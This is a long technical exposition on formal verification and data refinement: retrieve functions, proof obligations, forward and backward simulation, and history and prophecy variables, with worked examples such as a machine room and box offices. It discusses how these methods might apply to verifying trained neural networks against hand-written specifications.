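# Proving Learned Components Correct Against Hand-Written Specifications by Abstraction and Refinement

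## Background: specifications, implementations and trained networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a stated requirement. A proof covers every input the requirement mentions, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. The requirement has to be exact enough to reason about, so the work starts from a formal specification, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do".

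For most of the history of program verification, people wrote both the specification and the program. With machine learning, a person still writes down what a component must do, but training on examples produces the component, and somebody then has to show that it meets the specification. A standard method for ordinary programs relies on translating the data the program stores into the terms the specification uses. It is harder to say how much of that method carries over to a trained neural network, because nobody decided how the network would store information.

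### States, operations and invariants

A program's state is the values it stores between steps. An operation is any part of the program that can read the state, change it and return a result. *Systematic Software Development Using VDM*, Jones's textbook on the Vienna Development Method (one of the oldest formal methods), introduces both with a small calculator. The calculator's state is one register that holds a natural number. One of its operations, DIVIDE, takes a number d, returns a quotient r and leaves the remainder in the register.

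The specification of DIVIDE consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what must hold before the operation starts, here that d is not zero. The postcondition relates the state before the operation to the result and the state after it. Here, d × r plus the new register value must equal the old register value, and the new value must be smaller than d. If the register holds 17 and d is 5, the only valid result is r = 3, with the remainder 2 left in the register. The postcondition doesn't prescribe a method of dividing, so repeated subtraction and long division both satisfy it. If the precondition fails, the program may do anything.

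A postcondition can also allow more than one outcome. Jones specifies a sorting operation that must order records by their keys but may put two records with the same key in either order. So a specification defines the permitted results, and an implementation must produce one of them.

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every operation preserves, so it holds for as long as the program runs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gives an example in which a producer puts messages into a shared buffer with room for b messages and a consumer takes them out. One counter tracks messages sent and another tracks messages received. The producer waits while the counters differ by b, and the consumer waits while they are equal. The goal is to prove that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and b. This bound is true but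 too weak to prove on its own, because it allows a state in which the buffer is full while the counters are equal, and from that state the producer would overfill the buffer. Lamport therefore proves a stronger condition, which relates the counters to the actual number of messages in the buffer and implies the bound. Much of the work in this kind of proof is finding a condition strong enough that every operation preserves it.

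The bound on the buffer is a safety property, Lamport's term for a statement that something will not happen. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that a program terminates. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes safety by treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after finitely many steps, and no continuation from there can undo the violation.

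The technical term "safety property" is narrower than the everyday word "safety". "The program never divides by zero" is a safety property even if a division by zero would hurt nobody. "Every emergency call eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because however long the caller has waited, the answer may still come. Safety properties can be proved with invariants, while a liveness proof must show that some process cannot go on forever without reaching its goal.

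### Two routes to one result

A specification and a program seldom store the same kind of thing. Jones specifies a spelling checker whose state is a set of words. A program that has to search quickly might keep the words in a list, or in tables nested letter by letter. The set is the abstract state and the list is the concrete state. A retrieve function translates each concrete state into the abstract state it represents; for the list, it simply discards the order. Hoare (1972), in *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations*, gave an early formal account of such proofs. The picture behind them is small:

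```
abstract state ---- abstract operation ----> abstract state
      ^                                            ^
      | translate                                  | translate
      |                                            |
concrete state ---- concrete operation ----> concrete state
```

Translating first and then acting abstractly must give the same result as acting concretely first and then translating. These are the two routes from the bottom left corner of the diagram to the top right.

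*Functional Semantics of Modules* (Gannon, Hamlet and Mills, 1984) gives an example with fractions. Its program stores a fraction as a pair of integers, and a procedure raises the fraction to a power by raising each integer separately. Suppose the pair is (4, 6) and the power is 2. Translating the pair into a fraction first gives 2/3, and squaring that gives 4/9. Squaring the pair first gives (16, 36), which also translates to 4/9. The pair (2, 3) could also represent 2/3, since several concrete states may represent one abstract state as long as each concrete state has a definite meaning.

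When the specification permits several results, "agree" must be read more loosely. *Abstract interpretation as anti-refinement* (2013) requires acting and then translating to be more precise than translating and then acting, which means the concrete route must end at something the abstract route permits. A short list of proof rules gives the obligations for each operation, and a retrieve relation replaces the function when one concrete state may represent several abstract ones.

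### Neural networks as programs

A neural network is a function from vectors of numbers to vectors of numbers, with many adjustable parameters called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that people commonly see a trained network as a program that emerges from data, with no human guidance on how to perform the computation.

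Each layer of a feed-forward network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, computing a new vector at each step from the current item and the previous step's vector. A transformer layer, the building block of most language models, handles all the positions of a sequence together. Each position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The values that a network's units compute are called activations, and the hidden state is the vector of activations at a given layer or time step.

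A recurrent network fits the two-route picture most easily. Its hidden state is its stored data, like the calculator's register, and reading one item is an operation. A feed-forward network stores nothing between calls, so its hidden states are more like the intermediate steps of a calculation.

### Soundness, completeness and proof tools

A formal proof, in Lamport's usage, is one detailed enough for a computer to check. A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does, and complete if the method reports success whenever the property holds. Soundness is essential because certifying a faulty program is worse than giving no answer. It does not by itself make a method useful, since a method that always gives up is also sound.

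An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To prove that a network obeys a rule, one uses the solver to search for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but produces an output that breaks the postcondition. If none exists, the rule holds. ReLU units make this search slow because each unit either passes its input on or blocks it, so a network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and it is widely believed that no method can solve such problems quickly in every case.

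With a proof assistant, a person writes the proof, often with automated help for the routine parts, and the program checks each step against the rules of a logic. This suits arguments too general for a solver, such as an induction over input sequences of every length. Engineers can also use a solver and a proof assistant together, each for part of the work. Vehicle, a specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, has a backend that connects proofs about a network to Agda, a proof assistant in which an engineer can reason about the larger system that contains the network.

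Soundness always holds relative to some mathematical model of the program, and with networks the model and the program can differ. Many verifiers treat the weights and activations as real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. A certificate can therefore be correct for the real-valued network but false for the deployed one. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point counterexamples to certificates issued for the real-valued version.

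### Two senses of "refinement"

The literature uses the word "refinement" for two activities. Data refinement replaces an abstract state and its operations with concrete ones, so that no user of the operations can observe a behaviour the specification forbids. *Building a refinement checker for Z* (2011), which deals with a specification notation based on set theory, describes it as substituting a concrete specification for an abstract one while keeping the behaviour consistent. The step from a set of words to a list of words is data refinement. Jones prefers the term "reification", after Michael Jackson remarked that "refinement" hardly suits a move from a clean mathematical abstraction to a messy machine representation.

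Abstraction refinement starts from an existing system that is too large to check directly. The analyst instead checks a coarser model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more, called an over-approximation. If no behaviour of the coarse model violates the specification, no behaviour of the original does either, but a violation in the coarse model may be a false alarm. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, illustrates this with a traffic light that runs through red, green and yellow and must always return to red. Suppose the model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because yellow follows green, "go" can follow "go", so the model contains a run that stays on "go" forever, which the real light cannot do. Their procedure detects the false alarm, splits the abstract state that caused it and checks again. On a Fujitsu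 chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit storage elements), it found a subtle error after three rounds of splitting.

Data refinement and abstraction refinement both rule out behaviours, which may be why they share a name. Data refinement produces the program, or something closer to it, while abstraction refinement changes only the model that the checker examines. One proof can involve both. For example, to show that a network meets its specification, a verifier may start with a crude over-approximation and sharpen it several times.

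### A representation without a designer

Jones considers the choice of representation the crucial decision a designer makes to gain efficiency. Writing down the retrieve function afterwards takes little effort because the designer already has an interpretation in mind, for example that a list holds the words and their order doesn't matter. In Jones's experience, writing it down often uncovers errors.

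With a trained network, there is no such person to ask. Engineers choose the architecture, the training data and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that one can partly specify each of these and still lack a full specification of the resulting model. Training determines what the hidden values represent, if they represent anything a person would recognise, and it leaves no documentation. The network does not come with a retrieve function, so somebody has to find one and show that it is correct.

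Writing the specification is a separate problem from interpreting the network's hidden values. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks where the vocabulary of a specification would come from. A rule in ordinary logic needs predicates such as "is a pedestrian", but the input to a camera system is an array of pixels, in which no such predicate appears. This difficulty would remain even if every hidden value in the network had a clear meaning. Conversely, for some tasks, such as following the moves of a simple machine, the specification is easy to write but the hidden state is still opaque.

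Even at a network's inputs and outputs, where people choose the encoding, the vectors a proof covers can include some that represent nothing. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Suppose an engineer encodes the two possible values of an input, "No" and "Yes", as 0.0 and 1.0. A verifier can be restricted to exactly those two numbers, but such either-or conditions drastically increase the computation the search needs, so the usual practice is to allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. The proof then has to cover values such as 0.97, which represents neither answer. This is mostly a nuisance at the input, where the engineer knows which vectors matter. Nobody starts with that knowledge for a hidden state, so a retrieve function would have to define which vectors represent something as well as what they represent.

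*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) considers a loop of sensor, perception network, controller and physical dynamics. It identifies the sensor and the network as difficult to model because modern networks are large, sensors are complex and the conditions around them change. A common response is to state a contract, which is an assumption about what those parts deliver, and prove that the system is safe if the contract holds. Such a proof does not measure how safe the system is when the contract fails.

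### Behaviour and hidden state

A proof about a network can concern its visible behaviour or its hidden state. The usual verification problem concerns behaviour, and is to determine whether the network's output satisfies a postcondition Q for every input that satisfies a precondition P. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an example. Its network takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft and returns one of five pieces of advice to the pilot. One of the rules its engineers wrote is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving closer. The engineers understand the inputs and outputs that this rule mentions, so the rule can be stated without reference to the network's hidden state.

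Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, reflected this focus. Early in 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues listed properties of hidden neurons among the things it could not express without special tooling. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) removes that limit by letting users declare a hidden node by name, type and shape and write constraints on its value. Deciding which constraints are worth writing still requires someone to know what the node's values represent.

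There is a case for judging a module only by its external behaviour. Gannon and colleagues define correctness by comparing a module's inputs and outputs over any sequence of operations, and they remark that, strangely, the representation function does not appear in this definition. It appears only in a theorem. The module is correct if there is a representation function such that, for every operation, running the implementation and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then applying the specified operation. On this view, the representation function is a tool for proving things about behaviour. A component with no memory between calls, such as the ACAS Xu network, can often be verified without one, because a solver can check its inputs and outputs directly.

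Because a recurrent network has memory, a claim about it has to hold after any number of inputs, and checking each length in turn never finishes. The usual solution is to prove an invariant, which is a condition on the stored state, so the proof has to examine the hidden vector. The invariant does not have to give that vector a readable meaning, and could simply be a region of space that the vector never leaves. However, translating the state into the specification's terms is the method with the longest record in ordinary software.

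People may also want to know what a network's hidden state represents, for example whether a driving network's state represents a pedestrian in a scene where the car would have stopped anyway. A proof of behaviour cannot show this, because modules that store different values can behave identically. A fraction module that reduces every pair to lowest terms can give the same answer to every question as one that never does. Conversely, a network may encode the right abstract state in its hidden vector and still produce a forbidden output if later layers process that state incorrectly.

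## Retrieve functions and the proof obligations of data refinement

Hoare's 1972 paper turned the two-route diagram into a proof method. In the acknowledgement, Hoare credits Doug Ross and the people in the reference list, and calls the paper "little more than my belated understanding and formalisation of their original work". Those people include Milner, who had defined simulation between programs a year earlier.

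A group at IBM's Vienna laboratory had come to similar proofs in the late 1960s through the practical problem of writing a precise definition of PL/I, a very large programming language. Jones (2001), in *The Transition from VDL to VDM*, recalls joining the group after testing the first PL/I compiler at Hursley in England. The compiler passed 635 hand-written test cases but then failed on an embarrassing number of customers' programs.

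Hursley and Vienna had different models of how a running program finds its local variables. To show whether the two were equivalent, Peter Lucas combined them into one larger machine that updated both sets of variables at once. He proved that every operation preserved a stated link between the two sets, and then argued that the variables no longer needed could be removed. Lucas's link could be any relation, but Jones instead used a function from the program's representation back to the abstraction. The group knew that this was strictly less powerful, but saw the restriction as a useful discipline because they thought a good specification should not need more.

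### A machine room

For example, a machine must not run while anyone is in the room with it. The abstract state s is the set of people in the room, initially empty. The program stores the same people in a list l, in order of arrival and without duplicates. A prime marks a variable's value after an operation.

| Operation | Precondition | Effect on the set | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTER(p) | p is not in the room | s′ = s ∪ {p} | append p to the end |
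| LEAVE(p) | p is in the room | s′ = s \ {p} | remove the first match for p |
| START | the room is empty | s′ = s | l′ = l |

START runs the machine through one complete cycle, so nobody can enter during a cycle. The retrieve function, retr(l) = elems(l), maps a list to the set of its elements, so [A, B] and [B, A] both represent {A, B}. *Using Z*, by Woodcock and Davies, works through a similar example, a system that tracks the staff inside a building and limits their number.

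### The obligations

In the formulas below, a is an abstract state and c is a concrete state that satisfies the program's invariant, so here c is a list without duplicates. The specified operation has precondition preA and postcondition postA, and the program's version has precondition preC and postcondition postC.

The retrieve function has to be total, which means that every such c has a translation. Every list has a set of elements, so here there is nothing to prove. Adequacy is the requirement in the other direction, that every abstract state has at least one representation:

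```
∀a · ∃c · retr(c) = a
```

For the machine room, listing each member of the set once, in any order, gives a suitable list. A set of n people has n! such lists, and one is enough.

Jones describes failures that show why adequacy is worth checking. A date packed into two bytes leaves seven bits for the year, enough for 128 years. If the specification puts no limit on years, most of its dates have no representation. In another case, students stored a spelling dictionary as arrays nested letter by letter, with an empty pointer to mark the end of a word. Once the dictionary contained "and", they could not add "an", so they had to put an end-of-word flag in every array. Sometimes the specification is at fault because its invariant admits states that no sequence of operations produces. The remedy then is to tighten the specification. In Jones's experience, checking adequacy is more likely to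 uncover an important error than checking the operations.

The program must also start in the right place. If c₀ and a₀ are the initial states, the rule is:

```
retr(c₀) = a₀
```

The empty list translates to the empty set, so the machine room passes.

Each operation then has two rules of its own. The domain rule says that the program's operation must work wherever the specified one must:

```
∀c · preA(retr(c)) ⇒ preC(c)
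```

The result rule says that whatever the program's operation does from such a state, the translated outcome is one the specification permits:

```
∀c, c′ · preA(retr(c)) ∧ postC(c, c′) ⇒ postA(retr(c), retr(c′))
```

An operation's inputs and outputs are the same in the specification and the program, since only the stored state needs translating. The result rule is an implication, so the program can settle choices that the specification left open. In Jones's example of a pool of memory blocks, the specification allows OBTAIN to return any free block, while the program keeps the free blocks in a list and returns the first.

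One more condition concerns the program alone. Whenever preC holds, the operation must be able to finish in a state that satisfies the invariant.

ENTER, the first of the three operations, satisfies both rules. If p is not in elems(l), then p does not occur in l, which gives the domain rule. Appending p adds exactly p to the set of elements, which gives the result rule. Because p was not already in l, the longer list still has no duplicates.

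LEAVE takes a little more work. The domain rule holds because a member of elems(l) must occur somewhere in l. For the result rule, split the list at the first match, so that l = u ++ [p] ++ v, where ++ joins lists and p does not occur in u. After the operation the list is u ++ v. Compare the two routes:

```
act, then translate:   elems(u) ∪ elems(v)
translate, then act:   elems(u) ∪ (elems(v) \ {p})
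```

The two sets are equal exactly when p does not occur in v. Since l has no duplicates, it doesn't.

For START, the domain rule holds because only the empty list has an empty set of elements, and the result rule holds because neither version changes its state. But a START that ran the machine with people in the room would also pass. The domain rule stops a program from narrowing a precondition but not from widening it, and the result rule covers only states in which the specified precondition holds, since meeting the precondition is the caller's responsibility.

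To make the program do the check, the specification has to drop the precondition and put the check into the postcondition. START then runs the machine and returns "started" if s is empty, and otherwise only returns "refused". Woodcock and Davies specify file system operations this way, adding an error report for each situation in which the basic operation would be undefined. The domain rule for the new START is trivial. The result rule now requires the program to answer "started" exactly when elems(l) is empty, so the program only has to test whether l is the empty list. From here on, START means this version.

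### From single operations to whole histories

The rules mention one operation at a time, whereas a user cares about whole histories of use. Induction closes the gap.

Suppose a user carries out a series of operations, always respecting the specified preconditions. The program starts in state c₀ and the specification in a₀, and retr(c₀) = a₀ by the initial-state rule. Now suppose that retr(cᵢ) = aᵢ after i operations. The next operation's precondition is true in aᵢ, so by the domain rule the program's version can run from cᵢ, and it ends in some valid state cᵢ₊₁. By the result rule, the specification permits a move from aᵢ to retr(cᵢ₊₁) with the same output. Let aᵢ₊₁ be retr(cᵢ₊₁), so that the states also match after i + 1 operations. By induction, they match after every operation in the series.

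So every run of the program has a matching run of the specification with the same inputs and outputs. For the machine room, showing this takes two proofs about the state, two for each of the three operations, and a check that no operation creates a duplicate. Woodcock and Davies define refinement by comparing every possible sequence of operations on the two data types. They note that this may be hard to establish directly, so they replace it with a step-by-step comparison called a simulation. For a recurrent network, the same induction would let a proof about one step cover input sequences of every length.

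The induction does not use adequacy. Jones says that the validity of the rules relies on it, because the domain and result rules are statements about all concrete states and would hold trivially if there were none. But the initial-state rule supplies one concrete state, and the condition that operations can always finish supplies the rest. Adequacy is useful as an early warning. If an operation has to reach an abstract state that has no representation, nobody can write the program's version of that operation, and learning this early saves the effort of trying.

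The induction also assumes that only the given operations can access the list. Tennent recalls in *Correctness of Data Representations in Algol-like Languages* that Hoare called the validity of the method "a fairly obvious theorem". A rigorous proof for realistic programming languages nevertheless took longer. Tennent attributes the delay to the lack of a satisfactory mathematical account of local variables in languages whose procedures can take other procedures as arguments, and offers a new model of such languages to provide that account.

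### Dropping the invariant

Suppose the program's state can now be any list of people, including one with duplicates, and nothing else changes. If A leaves when the list is [A, A, B], LEAVE(A) removes the first match and produces [A, B], which translates to {A, B}. Translating the original list first also gives {A, B}, but removing A from that set gives {B}. The two results differ, so the result rule fails.

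The program is unchanged and still correct, because the list [A, A, B] never arises as long as callers respect the precondition of ENTER. The proof fails because the result rule covers all concrete states, which, without the invariant, include lists the program never builds. The proof therefore needs the invariant to restrict the states the rules must cover, and we must also prove that every operation preserves it.

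A programmer could also change LEAVE so that it removes every match. The two routes then agree on all lists, with or without duplicates. Woodcock and Davies define the corresponding operation in their building system this way. The program then has to go through the whole list each time, whereas the original could stop at the first match. The more the code relies on an invariant, the stronger the invariant the proof needs.

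Code that relies on an invariant goes wrong when a later change breaks the invariant. Suppose a new version of ENTER accepts a second swipe of the same badge and appends the name again. A person who swipes twice and leaves once stays on the list, and START refuses to run even though the room is empty. This is only a nuisance, but the same mistake would be worse in Jones's pool of memory blocks, where the proof of OBTAIN also depends on the absence of duplicates. If block 5 is on the free list twice, the program can give it to two users at once.

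For a trained network, somebody would have to find the invariant as well as the translation. They would have to describe a set that contains every hidden vector the network reaches, and show that no step from a vector in the set leads outside it.

### Specifications that store more than anyone can see

The program can instead replace the list with a single number n, the count of people in the room. ENTER adds one, LEAVE subtracts one, and START returns "started" exactly when n is zero. If callers respect the preconditions, every output is the one the specification requires.

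This program has no retrieve function, because one would have to map the number 1 to two different sets. If A enters the empty room, n is 1 and the abstract state is {A}. If B enters instead, n is again 1 but the abstract state is {B}.

The problem is in the specification, which stores names that don't affect any of its outputs. Jones calls this implementation bias. A specification is biased with respect to a given collection of operations if it has different states that no sequence of those operations can distinguish. Here, the states {A} and {B} always give the same outputs. If we add an operation that checks whether a particular person is inside, the names affect the output, so the set is no longer biased and the counter is no longer correct.

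Jones introduces the idea with a queue. The biased version stores every item that ever joined and a count of how many have left. The states ([a, b, c], 1) and ([b, c], 0) both describe a queue of b followed by c, and no operation can distinguish them. A program that stores only [b, c] behaves identically, but nobody can recover a from it. The ordinary queue also becomes biased if the removal operation no longer shows which item it removed. The user can then detect only how many items are left, so a single number would be a better abstract state. Without a removal operation, the user can detect only whether the queue is empty.

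When Jones and others applied this test to older specifications, they found few biased ones, and the causes were rather subtle. There are also good reasons to accept some bias. The full list of operations may not be known yet, and a state that holds only what the current operations need can make later ones very hard to add. In other cases, the specification needs the extra information to describe a choice left to the program. Jones's example is a symbol table, which assigns an address to each name in a program. The specification allows any unused address, so its state has to record which address each name received. An implementation can list the names and use each one's position as its address. It behaves correctly, but it fails adequacy because no list represents a table with gaps between the addresses.

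The rules for retrieve functions are thus sufficient but not necessary, so failure to find a retrieve function does not show that a program is wrong. This matters for learned components because a network trained only to give START's answers need not store names and might learn to count instead. A search of its hidden state for the set of people would then find nothing, even if the network never made a mistake.

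### Replacing the function by a relation

The way out is to return to something like Lucas's more general link. In Z, the notation that Woodcock and Davies teach, a retrieve relation rel(a, c) says that c may represent a. With initA and initC for the conditions on the initial states, the rules become:

```
initial state:  ∀c · initC(c) ⇒ ∃a · initA(a) ∧ rel(a, c)

domain rule:    ∀a, c · rel(a, c) ∧ preA(a) ⇒ preC(c)

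result rule:    ∀a, c, c′ · rel(a, c) ∧ preA(a) ∧ postC(c, c′)
                            ⇒ ∃a′ · postA(a, a′) ∧ rel(a′, c′)
```

The domain rule is the same as before, except that it now covers every abstract state related to c. The result rule changes more because c′ may now have several translations, whereas a function gave only one, which was the abstract state after the operation. The proof must show that the specification permits at least one of these translations as the next step from a. The induction works as before, building the abstract run by choosing a suitable a′ at each step.

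The counter cannot be proved correct with a retrieve function, but a relation gives a short proof. Let rel(s, n) mean that s has n members. The initial count 0 is related to the empty set. If p enters, p was not in s, so s ∪ {p} is a permitted next state and has n + 1 members. If p leaves, p was in s, so n was at least 1 and s \ {p} has n − 1 members. START's answer is right because a set has zero members only when it is empty.

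Woodcock and Davies give a similar example with a program that computes averages. The specification keeps the whole sequence of numbers entered, while the program keeps only their sum and count. The sequences [2, 4] and [3, 3] both become a sum of 6 and a count of 2, so there is a function from abstract states to concrete ones, but no retrieve function, which would have to go from concrete to abstract. Entering 5 extends the abstract sequence and raises the sum to 11 and the count to 3, so the relation still holds and both versions give a mean of 11/3. Jones also names averages as a case where a biased specification can be clearer, since "store the numbers, then average them" is easier to understand than a description of running totals.

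The general rules have no adequacy obligation, so the symbol table satisfies them with its original retrieve function as the relation. Woodcock and Davies show that the result rule simplifies if the relation gives each concrete state exactly one abstract state. There is then only one candidate for a′, so we can check it directly without searching. Otherwise, Jones warns, the "there exists" in the result rule makes the proofs harder.

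Outputs prevent a developer from meeting the proof obligations by relating every concrete state to every abstract state. Suppose the count 1 represented the empty set as well as the sets with one member. The rules apply to every abstract state related to 1, so START would have to return "started" for the empty set and "refused" for {A}, and no program can do both. If START had no output and kept its original precondition, a program that stored nothing and accepted every operation would satisfy the specification, with its one state related to every set of people.

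Even these rules cannot prove every correct program correct. If the specification makes an arbitrary choice early and the program makes the same choice later, the abstract state already contains a decision that the program has yet to make. The proof then has to run in the opposite direction, using what Woodcock and Davies call backwards simulation.

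## Simulation relations and what a refinement proof guarantees

The rules for retrieve functions and relations start from a translation between states. In *Data Refinement Refined*, He, Hoare and Sanders (1986) instead define refinement by what whole programs do with a data type, without mentioning any translation. They then ask which translations are enough to prove it.

### Refinement as visible behaviour

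In their account, a data type has a set of states, an initialisation, some operations and a finalisation. The initialisation takes values from the surrounding program and sets up the state, and the finalisation passes values back and discards the state. Woodcock and Davies handle outputs by collecting them in a sequence, which the finalisation delivers. A complete program initialises the type, applies operations in any combination of sequence, choice, branching and recursion, and then finalises. Its meaning is the set of pairs of starting and final values that it can produce.

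Let P(A) be a program running on the abstract type and P(C) the same program running on the concrete type. Then C refines A if, for every complete program P:

```
P(C) ⊆ P(A)
```

Every result the program can produce with the concrete type is also possible with the abstract type, but the reverse need not hold. The definition doesn't mention stored states, so a machine room that keeps only a head count can refine one that keeps a set of names.

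There are infinitely many programs to check, so the proof again goes operation by operation, with one extra condition for the initialisation and one for the finalisation. Each condition is a version of the two-route square, with a relation between abstract and concrete states on its vertical sides. De Roever's *Data Refinement* explains that there are four ways to turn the square into an inclusion. Only two of them, forward and backward simulation, let us place squares side by side and infer a result for the whole row.

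### Forward simulation

Write X ; Y for "first X, then Y". Let AI, AF and Aᵢ be the abstract initialisation, finalisation and operations, with CI, CF and Cᵢ their concrete counterparts. A forward simulation is a relation R from abstract to concrete states such that:

```
CI      ⊆  AI ; R
R ; Cᵢ  ⊆  Aᵢ ; R      for every operation i
R ; CF  ⊆  AF
```

The middle line says that if we go from an abstract state to a concrete state that represents it, and then take a concrete step, we could have reached the same place by taking the abstract step first. For a program with one operation, the proof of refinement takes three lines:

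```
CI ; C₁ ; CF  ⊆  AI ; R ; C₁ ; CF
              ⊆  AI ; A₁ ; R ; CF
              ⊆  AI ; A₁ ; AF
```

R enters at the initialisation, moves right past each operation and disappears at the finalisation. Longer programs only give it further to travel.

These inclusions assume that every operation has some outcome from every state. Woodcock and Davies ensure this by adding a value for "undefined" and letting an operation outside its precondition produce anything, including that value. The middle inclusion then contains both the domain rule and the result rule.

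He and colleagues point out that a developer can also solve the middle inclusion for Cᵢ, calculating the concrete operation instead of guessing one and checking it. Given R and the abstract operation, there is a most permissive concrete operation that satisfies the inclusion. It may move from state c to c′ if every abstract state that c represents has a permitted next state that c′ represents. In the machine room, if the count is 3 and a new person enters, every set of three people who might be inside becomes a set of four, so the count must become 4.

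### When the specification chooses too early

Forward simulation cannot prove every correct refinement. Woodcock and Davies illustrate this with two box offices, the Apollo theatre and the Phoenix cinema. Customers book by telephone and collect their tickets on arrival. The Apollo is the specification. Suppose there is one customer and two tickets, numbered 1 and 2.

| Operation | Apollo (specification) | Phoenix (implementation) |
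|---|---|---|
| BOOK | puts either ticket aside | notes that there is a booking |
| ARRIVE | hands over the ticket it put aside | hands over either ticket |

The customer cannot tell the Phoenix from the Apollo, because in both places the customer calls, arrives and receives ticket 1 or ticket 2. The Phoenix therefore refines the Apollo.

No forward simulation R works here. After BOOK, the Phoenix is in the state "booked", which R must relate to some state of the Apollo. If R relates it to "1 aside", the inclusion for ARRIVE fails, because the Phoenix may hand over ticket 2 from "booked" but the Apollo can hand over only ticket 1 from "1 aside". Choosing "2 aside" fails in the same way. Relating "booked" to both states doesn't help, because the forward rule has to hold for each of them.

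A backward simulation is a relation S in the other direction, from concrete to abstract states:

```
CI ; S  ⊆  AI
Cᵢ ; S  ⊆  S ; Aᵢ      for every operation i
CF      ⊆  S ; AF
```

This time the proof introduces S at the finalisation and moves it left. Let S relate "booked" to both "1 aside" and "2 aside". If ARRIVE hands over ticket 2, the rule requires that some Apollo state related to "booked" could have led to the same outcome, and "2 aside" could. For BOOK, the rule requires that the Apollo could have reached both "1 aside" and "2 aside" from its starting state, and it could. The proof works back from the outcome to the choice the specification must have made. The last inclusion also requires S to relate every concrete state to at least one abstract state. Without it, an empty relation would satisfy the other two inclusions.

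If the Phoenix is instead the specification and the Apollo the implementation, forward simulation works. The difficulty arises only when the implementation postpones a choice.

Woodcock and Davies use the code-breaking game Mastermind as an example. The specification picks a random secret code when the player switches the game on, then answers each guess truthfully. An implementation can instead postpone the choice, keeping every code that is consistent with its answers so far until only one remains. The player cannot detect this cheating, and it is a correct refinement. In this theory, a "random" choice is one that the specification leaves open, and an implementation may settle it in whichever way is worst for the user.

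### In what sense the two methods are complete

He Jifeng and colleagues prove that if C refines A, some combination of forward and backward simulations can show it. The proof uses an intermediate type B, with a backward simulation between B and A and a forward simulation between B and C.

B comes from a standard construction in which each state is, roughly, the set of abstract states the specification might be in after the operations so far. In the box office example, B is in the single state {1 aside, 2 aside} after a booking. B is deterministic because each series of operations leads to exactly one such set, and forward simulation is always enough when the specification is deterministic.

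The theorem requires S to relate each concrete state to only finitely many abstract states, except in the special case where anything may happen. De Roever adds that when proofs must also cover termination, a similar limit applies to the choices within the abstract operations.

The theorem guarantees that a simulation relation exists, but not that we can check it in practice. Suppose the specification is deterministic, as it is for a board game in which each move has exactly one result. If the implementation is correct, one forward simulation relates a to c whenever some sequence of operations can lead the specification to a and the implementation to c. Checking that relation requires knowing where every sequence leads, which simulation was meant to make unnecessary. A recurrent network that tracks such a game correctly therefore has a forward simulation, but there may be no short description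 of it that a person could find or a solver could use.

### History and prophecy variables

Abadi and Lamport kept the retrieve function and changed the program's state instead. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (presented in 1988, journal version 1991) deals with systems that may run forever. Each state has a visible part and an internal part. A specification consists of a state machine and a supplementary property, usually a requirement that something eventually happen.

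A refinement mapping is a function from the implementation's states to the specification's states. It must preserve the visible part of each state, map initial states to initial states, and map each step to one the specification permits or to no change. It must also map every complete run of the implementation to one that satisfies the specification's supplementary property. The first three requirements concern only single states or pairs of states, so an engineer can check them without reasoning about whole runs.

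Abadi and Lamport give three reasons why a correct implementation may have no refinement mapping. The specification may keep state that the implementation discards. For example, a specification may keep an unbounded clock value but display only its last bit, while the implementation alternates between 0 and 1. The specification may also make a choice before the implementation does, as in the Apollo example. Or it may take more steps than the implementation, as when the specification of a clock counts internal seconds one at a time and the implementation counts them in tens.

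The remedy is to add auxiliary variables to the implementation, which exist only for the proof and don't affect visible behaviour. One kind, a history variable, records what has already happened. In the machine room, the head count n alone has no retrieve function. If we add a history variable h that records who is inside, the state becomes (n, h), and the function that returns h is a retrieve function.

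A prophecy variable holds a prediction of what will happen. In the Phoenix, let p be a prediction of which ticket the clerk will hand over. The state "booked" with p = 2 then maps to "2 aside", and the mapping is a function again. According to Lamport's note on the paper, Jim Saxe had found a simple example that history variables could not handle and devised a more complicated mapping rule for it. Lamport saw that a new kind of auxiliary variable would make that rule unnecessary. Prophecy variables can also add the extra steps that a slow specification needs.

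A poorly chosen prophecy variable can rule out runs that the original system allowed. For example, a machine might count 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at any time or never. If we add a variable that predicts how many steps remain, its value must be a natural number that falls by one at each step. Every run must then stop, which rules out the run that counts forever. Abadi and Lamport prevent this by requiring that each state allow at least one prediction but only finitely many.

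Their completeness theorem guarantees that history and prophecy variables can always produce a refinement mapping for a correct implementation if three conditions hold. The 1991 version has the same three conditions.

The implementation must be machine closed, meaning that its supplementary property does not rule out any finite run the state machine can generate. Otherwise the state machine might allow every behavior, and only the supplementary property would restrict them. Auxiliary variables extend the state machine, so in that case they would record nothing useful.

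The specification must have finite invisible nondeterminism, which means that any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for what happened internally. The counting machine with a prediction of unlimited size violates this condition if we use it as the specification.

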